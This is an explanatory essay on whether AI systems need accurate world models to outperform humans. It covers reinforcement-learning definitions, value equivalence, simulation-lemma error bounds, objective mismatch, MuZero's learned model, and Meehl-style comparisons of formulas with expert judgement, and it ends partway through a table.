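# Whether AI systems must model the world accurately to outperform humans on specific tasks

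## What is a world model, and what would make it accurate?

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. A chess program's world model is the set of rules it uses to work out the board after each possible move. A person's includes the expectations that keep them from stepping in front of a train. AI systems now outscore people on many tasks, including some that seem to require a good grasp of how things work. Whether they need an accurate world model to do so affects how engineers should build them and how far anyone can trust a high score once conditions change. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "world model", "accurate" and "outperform" in several senses each.

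### A robot with two corridors

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards. To illustrate it, suppose a hospital robot takes medicine from the pharmacy to a ward by one of two corridors. The west corridor always takes 100 seconds. The east corridor usually takes 60 seconds, but on one trip in five someone pushes a bed into it after the robot has set off, and the trip takes 180 seconds.

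The state consists of the facts about the environment at one moment that affect what happens next, here the robot's position and the time on its clock. The actions are going east and going west. The transition function, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. If the robot leaves the pharmacy by the east corridor, it reaches the ward at 60 seconds with probability 0.8 and at 180 seconds with probability 0.2.

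A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. The value of a state is the total future reward the system can expect from that state under a given policy. If the robot loses one point every second, the pharmacy has a value of −(0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180) = −84 under the policy "always go east" and −100 under "always go west".

A robot with some version of the transition function can do this sum before it moves, and so pick the east corridor. This is planning, which means choosing actions by using a model to predict their consequences. Another robot may have only the rule "always go east", which an engineer typed in or the robot learned over a few hundred trial runs. It makes the same trips as the first robot but has no world model.

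Suppose the planner took its probabilities from a log of weekday trips. The training distribution is the range of cases in the training data and how often each kind occurs. A Saturday trip is out of distribution because the log contains few or no such trips.

### From Craik to neural networks

Histories of the idea usually begin with the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943), who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can use it to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. *What are mental models?*, a page by researchers on human reasoning, notes that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already written in 1896 of a reasoner who forms a diagram of the facts and experiments on it mentally.

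Several of Craik's examples were machines. One was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies much as the tide does, and so it gives the water level at each moment. Craik said the two have a similar "relation-structure", and he required this similarity only in the aspects under consideration. He thought any working model must break down somewhere outside those aspects, because it differs from the thing it imitates. So in the founding text, Craik already tied a model's quality to its purpose.

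Early AI researchers built world models by hand for toy environments. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned the idea. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his objection that "the world is its own best model" and credits the idea's revival to neural networks, which can learn a model from experience.

Since the revival, researchers have disagreed about whether a world model has to predict anything. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that it represent the current state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds a neural network. The network contains a world model in their sense if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can compute the robot's place on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. Researchers call such a function a probe.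 The network also uses that model if the motor commands can be computed from the robot's place alone. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can recover the floor plan from the raw camera image, because otherwise the map was already in the data.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a different definition, under which an object detector can provide input to a world model but is itself one only if it models change over time. A policy counts only if it explicitly models future states, observations or outcomes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) identifies two overlapping uses of the term, understanding the present and predicting the future, and ranks understanding first. Prediction matters more for a question about choosing well, because a correct dot on the floor plan does not show how long either corridor will take the hospital robot.

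*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several models on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. In four of them, linear probes recovered the state almost equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation a probe accounts for) of 0.89 or 0.90. Yet success at the task ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task with three evaluation seeds, and linear probes may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

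World models also differ in how they get into a system. Engineers can build one in as a separate part, by writing down the rules or by training a module to predict transitions. An implicit world model is one that researchers can recover from a system's behaviour or internal activity, although nobody built it in as a separate part. Li and colleagues cite navigation agents that were trained without an explicit model but in which other researchers found neural "maps". Language models may also contain implicit world models. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that text is full of events, actions and consequences, so a network that learns to predict text may learn something about how environments change. He also cautions that such training does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

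### Four things "accurate" can mean

The most common measure of a world model's accuracy is its error in predicting the next step. For example, a model might predict the robot's camera image half a second ahead by assuming that the corridor will keep looking as it does now. Five trips down the east corridor, one of them with a bed in the way, last 420 seconds in total, which makes 840 predictions. The model is badly wrong twice, when the bed comes into view and when someone wheels it away, so it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. But when the robot sets out from the pharmacy, the model always predicts a clear run of 60 seconds. If a blood sample must arrive within two minutes, a robot that relies on this model will go east, where one sample in five arrives late, even though every sample would arrive on time by the west corridor.

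Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a purer example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high until it is full. Columns are so rarely full that a program that picks one at random gives a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of states, even though it contains no information about the board. Zhu mentions a related problem. A network that predicts its own internal summary of a scene will be perfectly accurate but useless if it gives every scene the same summary. Similarly, a generated video can show the robot moving convincingly but ignore which way it was told to turn. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore separates predicting a plausible future from responding faithfully to actions and from being useful for decisions.

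A model can instead be accurate about the quantities on which a decision depends, and about little else. Take the model "the east corridor takes 84 seconds". It is wrong about every single trip, by 24 seconds or by 96, and exactly right about the average. For routine medicine it leads to the right choice every time. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of accuracy precise. They start from the update with which many planning methods calculate value:

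T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here A is the action that policy π picks in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state according to the model, v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a factor below one that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

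Ignoring reward and discount, if v is the clock time on arrival, the 84-second model and the true transition function both give 84. If v is 1 for arrival within two minutes and 0 otherwise, the model gives 1 and the true function gives 0.8. The blood sample therefore adds a function for which the false model gives the wrong value. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. For an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, they prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions in which a transition function can differ from the true one. With ten states and two actions, two policies and five functions leave up to 100 dimensions, while two policies and ten functions leave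 none.

A world model can also be incoherent. Both corridors end in the same lobby outside the ward, but a model trained on logs of whole trips may in effect contain two lobbies, one for arrivals from the east and one for arrivals from the west. It can reproduce every logged trip, yet it may fail when asked for a way back to the pharmacy by the other corridor, because nothing in it connects the two lobbies. Vafa and colleagues propose two tests for this kind of failure in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first is whether the model allows the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The second is whether it tells apart sequences that lead to different states by allowing some continuation after one but not the other, though the difference may show up only many moves later. The random disc-dropping program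 misses all of these differences.

A robot with a coherent model can still choose badly. If its floor plan is faultless but it puts the chance of a bed in the east corridor at one half, it will calculate a travel time of 120 seconds for that corridor and take the routine medicine west.

The remaining requirement is correctness in unfamiliar cases. If cleaners close half of the west corridor on Saturdays and the trip takes 200 seconds, a model with the exact weekday probabilities will still send Saturday's blood sample west, and it will arrive late. No test on weekday trips would have revealed the fault. Li and colleagues address this problem when they observe that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without being a model of the game in any useful sense. They think the crucial question is often whether high performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test.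 *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to investigate this for foundation models, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks. The experimenter gives the model new tasks whose answers depend only on the state, and checks whether it adapts as it would if it organised its inputs by state.

### What it means to outperform people

An AI system outperforms humans on a specific task if it gets a better score than named people on a stated set of cases. Suppose three hospital porters, moving at the robot's speed, make 200 weekday deliveries each. They remember the bad trips through the east corridor and always go west, averaging 100 seconds. The robot estimates a one in ten chance that a bed will block the east corridor, which is half the true figure. It predicts that going east will take 72 seconds, goes that way and averages 84. The robot beats the porters even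 though its model is wrong, because their model led them to choose the slower route. A fourth porter who knew that the east corridor is usually clear would also go east and tie with the robot.

The porters are not unusual. *Mental Models*, a short reference entry rather than a study, describes the models in people's heads as incomplete and typically containing errors and contradictions. To outperform the porters, the robot only has to be less wrong than they are about the things that affect the task, so its model can also contain errors.

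IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, played a known opponent, Garry Kasparov, but published comparisons often define the human side less clearly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding. The best systems had beaten the human score on six of them. On almost all of the tests, the systems had answered every question while the people had answered only a sample, in one case 3 per cent of the test. In one reading test with two possible labels, the human error rate was 18.2 per cent and the annotators' pay was unknown. In another test, the pay averaged $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous, and a system can learn accidental patterns in such data that a person has no way of finding.

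*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure. People and systems do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The people are a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and the result is the percentage of them that the system outperforms. This sample suits a measure of general ability. For a claim about radiology or bridge design, professionals would be the natural standard, because the general public would be too easy to outperform.

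Even in careful comparisons, the result can depend on which person the AI is compared with. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent that meets a business user's needs, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. The AI system trailed the better of the two on most tasks and matched or trailed both on three, but neither side was consistently ahead overall. The participants could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the AI system used. The AI system was therefore compared with people who had AI help, which is a harder standard to beat than a person alone and, for many jobs, closer to how people now work.

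The question of whether AI systems must model the world accurately to outperform humans has three parts: whether a system needs a model at all, how accurate its model must be if it uses one, and which cases the model must be accurate for. The hospital run doesn't require a model, since the rule "always go east" averages 84 seconds and beats the three porters. But researchers have proved that agents competent across a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their environment. A model used for the hospital run can be imprecise, because the east corridor takes 60 + 120p seconds on average, where p is the chance of a bed, and any estimate of p below one third leads to the right choice for routine medicine. The range of cases matters because the porters and the robot competed on weekdays, and their scores don't measure performance on Saturdays, when the west corridor takes twice as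 long.

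## How accurate must a model be to choose well on one task?

Suppose a courier can choose between a northern route that takes 30 minutes and a southern route that takes 40. One model predicts 60 minutes for the north and 75 for the south. It is wrong by 30 and 35 minutes, but a courier who relies on it correctly goes north. Another model predicts 36 minutes for the north and 35 for the south. It is wrong by only 6 and 5 minutes, but a courier who relies on it goes south and arrives ten minutes later than necessary. Those ten minutes are the courier's regret, the difference between a performance and the best possible one.

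The choice depends on which prediction is lower, so errors that push both predictions in the same direction partly cancel. The model that predicts 60 and 75 minutes adds about half an hour to each route and still predicts that the north route is faster. The model that predicts 36 and 35 adds six minutes to the faster route and takes five off the slower one. These errors total eleven minutes, more than the real gap of ten, so the model picks the slower route. If both errors were below five minutes, no model could reverse the order of these routes. If the routes took 30 and 31 minutes, both errors would have to stay below half a minute to guarantee the right order, but a wrong choice would add only one minute to the trip. In a single choice between two options, the regret is never larger than the combined size of the two errors.

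### How errors add up over many steps

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and a small error in every predicted transition can build up along the way. The standard result about this is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work on exploration by Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma compares the true environment with a model that has the same states, actions and rewards but a somewhat different transition function. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every state s and every policy π:

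|V_π(s) − V̂_π(s)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

V_π(s) is the true value of state s under policy π, and V̂_π(s) is the model's value for the same state and policy. The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The transition error ε is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones. Total variation is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The hospital robot that put the chance of a bed at 0.1 instead of 0.2 had a total variation error of 0.1, because it shifted 0.1 of probability from a blocked corridor to a clear one. Lobel and Parr use a distance measure twice as large, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator.

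The square in the formula comes from two sums. A state is worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the full reward at every step forever. Misplacing a share ε of the probability at the next step can therefore change the value by at most γε/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, discounted each time by another factor of γ, and adding up these errors divides the total by 1 − γ again.

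A model with ε = 0.01 misplaces 1 per cent of the probability. If γ is 0.5, the error in value is at most 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02, and the largest possible value is 2. If γ is 0.99, the error can be as large as 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 99, and the largest possible value is 100. The second guarantee is useless, since a state worth 100 might have a value of 1 in the model. The model is equally accurate about each step in both cases, but the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon.

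Lobel and Parr showed that the usual proof overstates the damage. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1 per cent at every step, so that after more than 100 steps the misplaced share exceeds all the probability there is. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t. When the model's rewards are exact, their bound simplifies to:

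γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0198 for γ = 0.5 and 49.7 for γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller one is possible without further assumptions. In the true environment, the system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and from which it never escapes. After 100 steps, the chance that it has fallen in is 63 per cent in the model but zero in the true environment.

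In planning, errors in value matter less than their effect on the planner's choices. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy according to the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the error in value. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by that error and overvalue the one it recommends by the same amount, so the two errors add, as they did for the courier. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the regret is therefore guaranteed to be at most 99.5 out of 100. To guarantee an error in value below 1 at this discount, the planner would need a model with an ε of about 0.0001, which is a demanding standard for anything learned from data.

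Model errors often do less harm in practice than these figures suggest. In the case that reaches the bound, the system has no choice to make, so an error of half the maximum value causes no regret. Errors do harm when they make a bad option look better than a good one, and they also have to occur where the system goes. If a robot's model is perfect for every hospital corridor but very inaccurate for the roof, ε is large because it is the largest error anywhere, but the error does no harm if the robot never visits the roof. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average over the states and actions that a policy reaches inside the model, although its constant is twice as large. The bound also allows for mistakes that forfeit all future reward, whereas a wrong turn in a corridor usually delays the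 robot by a few seconds, and a robot that sees where it has ended up can correct its course.

A model's accuracy, if measured only where a system usually goes, may not hold when the system changes its policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives another version of the lemma, in which the error is measured on the training data and an additional term is needed for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. Planning is a search for a better policy than the current one, so it tends to increase that term.

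### Models that get only the values right

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements must come from changing what the model learns to do, because the dependence on the horizon is tight and a sharper analysis of the same errors will not help. One such change is value equivalence, which requires the model to give the right value updates only for a chosen set of policies and functions. Each added policy or function imposes new equations on the model's probabilities, so fewer models qualify.

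Many models of the hospital's east corridor, for example, give the correct average of 84 seconds. One has every trip take 84 seconds, and another has half the trips take 70 and half take 98. Both false models are ruled out if the model must also give the correct share of trips that take less than two minutes, which is 0.8. Enough requirements of this kind leave only the true distribution. Grimm and colleagues proved that a new requirement rules out no more models if its function is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. They also showed that a few policies can stand in for all of them. If there are four actions, four policies are enough if between them they take every action in every state.

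Grimm and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood, the method engineers usually use to choose a model, can miss a value-equivalent one when the available models are too simple to describe the environment fully. Maximum likelihood selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. As a rough analogy, suppose a robot can store only one travel time for each corridor. The most common time for the east corridor is 60 seconds, but the average is 84. If the robot stores 60, it will choose the east corridor over one that reliably takes 70 seconds, even though the east corridor is slower on average.

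If the sets contain all policies and all functions, however, value equivalence demands too much. One of those functions could be 1 whenever a screen in the lobby shows the visiting hours and 0 otherwise. A model would have to predict the screen correctly to qualify, even though the robot's travel time has nothing to do with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore replaced arbitrary functions with the values of the policies themselves. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value in every state:

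ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in the set

This definition requires a model to get the total future reward right, but not the individual transitions that produce it. Grimm and colleagues prove that a proper value-equivalent model can give any behaviour to a feature of the state that affects no policy's value, such as the lobby screen or the background of an image. So even when the set contains every possible policy, many different models usually satisfy the definition, and most of them get parts of the environment wrong.

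All of these models nevertheless lead to an optimal policy, because each gives every policy its true value and so ranks the policies as the environment does. Grimm and colleagues show that it is enough to get the values right for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one of these policies can break the guarantee, because it may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

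The model "the east corridor takes 84 seconds" is proper value equivalent for delivering routine medicine, but not for delivering blood samples that must arrive within two minutes, where it is misleading even though the corridors are the same.

Good choices do not require exact values. Lobel and Parr's argument about planning uses only the errors in value. If no policy's value is wrong by more than some amount, the regret is therefore at most twice that amount, however poorly the model predicts the next state. In principle, a single task can require very little accuracy about the environment. But the values must be about right even for policies that nobody has tried, and the training data may contain little information about those.

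### Better predictions without better choices

Many engineers still train world models to predict the next state or observation, then hand them to a planner that seeks reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named a problem this can cause. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared how much reward a planner earned using it and how well it predicted recorded transitions, measured by the likelihood it gave them.

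Lambert and colleagues found that models with a higher likelihood on transitions from expert runs tended to yield more reward. They found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on transitions spread across the whole range of possible states. One would expect this if accuracy mattered mainly in the states that a good run passes through.

Lambert and colleagues then tried to construct a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to their expert runs, which scored above 179. An automatic search adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The two models produced similar plans except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions altered the outcome. Ordinary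 training may seldom produce a model like this, since the researchers had to search for it, but a good prediction score does not guarantee that a model will control well.

One partial remedy was to give more weight during training to transitions near the path of an expert run. This helped when the training set was small. But keeping only transitions very close to that path lowered performance, because the controller's own random variation carried the cart into states the model had not learned. The method also needs a nearly optimal run to start from, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

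Recent studies have found the same mismatch in newer kinds of model. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a model that predicts its own internal summary of the next image rather than the image itself. They gave a released model for PushT, the block-pushing task, five more rounds of training. The first round cut the prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. The next four cut the remaining error by 11 per cent, but success ended at only 94.7 per cent. Across the 15 versions they saved from three training runs, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.010.

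A success rate of 94 per cent leaves little room for improvement, so Cheung and He also tested starting positions that were rare in the training data. Success from these positions began at 80 per cent, rose to 89 per cent after the first epoch, and was 87.5 per cent after the fifth. In TwoRoom, where the system must get through a doorway, further training cut the prediction error by 93 per cent, and success changed by −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1. Each evaluation used only 50 test runs, so the experiment could not detect differences smaller than about four to seven points. Still, the PushT results resemble the courier's problem, in that reducing the errors helps while they are large enough to change a choice and may make no difference after that.

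Further training can even make planning worse. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that prediction error kept falling while the planner's reward sometimes rose and then collapsed. The paper's first two versions claimed that a score computed without running the planner could identify the best version of a model. The current version withdraws that claim, so running the planner remains the safer test.

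In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about language models that act in text environments such as ALFWorld, which sets household tasks like heating an apple and putting it in the bin. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to predict what it would observe after each action, and rewarded predictions that resembled the true observation. They also trained some copies with false targets, taken from other moments in the training data, and others with rewards decided by coin flips. The table shows the results when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

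| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 |

Agents kept most of their improvement in task performance even when training had made their predictions much worse. Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents compared more actions before choosing and spent far fewer steps going round in circles. When the prompt did not list the permitted actions, the agents trained on true observations completed 9.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, while those trained on mismatched observations completed 14.5 per cent. These agents reasoned in text and did not search through predicted outcomes, so we can infer little about planners from this result. It shows, however, that a system can improve after learning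 to predict its environment for reasons other than what it has learned about that environment.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging video-based world models by image quality repeats the objective mismatch, because a convincing image may not support a good decision. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes partial remedies but no general solution.

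Training on values directly has its own problems. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of training objectives that penalise errors in predicted value. The family includes the objective behind MuZero, the best-known system that plans with a model of this kind. As researchers normally use them, these objectives do not always lead to the correct model and value function, even though they are meant to produce accurate values. The paper proposes corrections.

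### How MuZero plans without predicting the board

MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used a perfect simulator of each board game to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three functions that neural networks learn together:

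s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)
r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)
p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The representation function h encodes recent observations o, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, as a set of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and estimates its value v and a policy p, which assigns a probability to each action. The small k counts how many steps ahead MuZero has looked.

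To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, with the encoded present position at its root. It does this through a series of simulations: 800 for each move in the board games and 50 in Atari. In each simulation, it works its way down from the root and at every hidden state s takes the action a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after taking the action. P, the policy prior, is the probability that the policy gave the action before any search. N(s) is how many times simulations have tried any action from s, N(s, a) is how many times they have tried this one, and c is a factor that changes slowly with the number of visits. An action gets a high score if it has led to good results, or if its prior is high and the search has rarely tried it. When a simulation reaches an action for the first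 time, the dynamics function computes the new hidden state, the prediction function estimates its value, and MuZero updates the averages along the path. After the simulations, it chooses a real move according to how often they tried each action at the root.

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions. At every step it compares its predictions of reward, value and policy with targets. The reward target is the reward the system received. The value target is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy target is the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. Training adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors.

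MuZero never has to predict the next board or video frame. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't require its hidden state to match the true state or to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. They write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves or play on after the game has ended, although its networks soon learn to give little probability to moves that never occur in play.

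This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and to slightly exceed it in Go. In Atari its median score across the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where human testers score 100 per cent. In Go the learned model was as useful for looking ahead as a perfect simulator, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which they thought was probably because the model was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior.

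The model may still have contributed to that prior. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network for Ms. Pacman without search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suggest that search results give the policy better examples to learn from. A planner can therefore help during training even if it adds little afterward.

### Where MuZero's model is reliable

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on its departure from proper value equivalence. This result describes the aim of training but not how close training gets to it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this by training 30 MuZero agents of their own on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without random events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They did not test Go or chess.

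The first and easiest test was to predict the rewards of the policy that had produced the model's training data. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew steadily as the model predicted further ahead, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. Since the model's predictions were not exact even in this case, it could not be fully value equivalent.

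He and colleagues then used the model to evaluate every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents had learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because a model that does not assign a higher value to a better policy will not help the agent find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

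To test how much this mattered for decisions, He and colleagues removed the policy prior from the search, giving every action the same initial probability. They also replaced MuZero's value estimates at the ends of the branches with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. Without the prior, planning with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than planning with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning with the learned model improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with the true dynamics did. It did not improve on the policy in Breakout.

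The policy prior normally makes a search faster by directing it to promising moves. He and colleagues found that in MuZero it also directs the search to moves for which the model is reliable. The prior is trained to imitate the agent's recent behaviour, which also produces the model's training data, so the prior favours the actions the model has been trained on most. In Cart Pole, simulations that followed the prior had smaller errors in predicted value than simulations that began with equal probabilities. MuZero's good decisions in these tests therefore depended partly on avoiding moves whose values its model would have predicted badly.

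Board games may suit learned models better. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero programs on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game) and the video games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a network that turned the hidden states back into images. Predictions became less accurate the further ahead the programs looked, but the errors generally grew less in the board games than in the video games. The errors were also larger for positions from the beginning of training, which the finished programs no longer encountered. That weakness matters against an opponent who seeks out unfamiliar positions, as attackers of other strong Go programs have done.

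In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won, and the reconstructed boards became blurred. Yet the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so these impossible moves did little harm. In Go, the program overestimated some positions and underestimated others, and the errors partly cancelled when the search averaged them. Guei and colleagues found that more simulations kept improving play in both board games, but that performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined once simulations reached the thousands. This was probably because larger searches relied more on predictions far ahead, where the model was least accurate.

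## What can make up for errors in a model?

Averaging over many positions helped the small MuZero programs play Go with an imperfect model. Other systems make up for errors by applying a crude rule the same way every time, by measuring the result of each action and correcting it, or by producing many candidate answers and keeping only those that pass a check.

### Formulas that predict better than experts

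In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of prisoners on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his crime and his previous offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole. His study is the earliest comparison between a formula and expert judgement known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). Predictions of success based on the count were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for those of two prison psychiatrists. For predictions of failure, the count was right 69 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists 30 and 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could set doubtful cases aside, whereas the count covered everyone.

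These percentages come from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed all the comparisons he could find between formulas and experts. There were 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one selects them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces long extracts from the book.

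In one of the studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A clerk put just two of the numbers the counsellors had, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. For men, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) For women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl did not count the overall difference as significant, but the counsellors were no more accurate than the equation despite their extra information.

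The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the experts. A clear difference meant, for example, that one side was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common.

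### Why crude formulas do so well

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Suppose an admissions officer weighs grades and test scores sensibly, and her considered opinion of each applicant would have a correlation of 0.50 with later success. Her actual ratings also depend on her mood and on the file she read before. If these influences are unrelated to success and vary as much as her considered opinion does, the correlation falls to 0.50/√2, or about 0.35. A formula that applied her weights consistently would reach 0.50 using only information she already has.

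In a study at the University of Illinois, 80 graduate students each predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Psychologists then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to each student's predictions. Each weighted sum predicted the real grades better than the student it was fitted to. The average correlation with the real grades was 0.33 for the students and 0.50 for the weighted sums.

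But Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the judges' weights had no particular advantage. He calls a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the outcome as well as possible. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, put the measures on a common scale, made sure each one counted in the right direction, and drew the weights at random. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the outcome, including those for regression, which fits the weights to past cases and was tested here on cases not used for fitting.

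| What was predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
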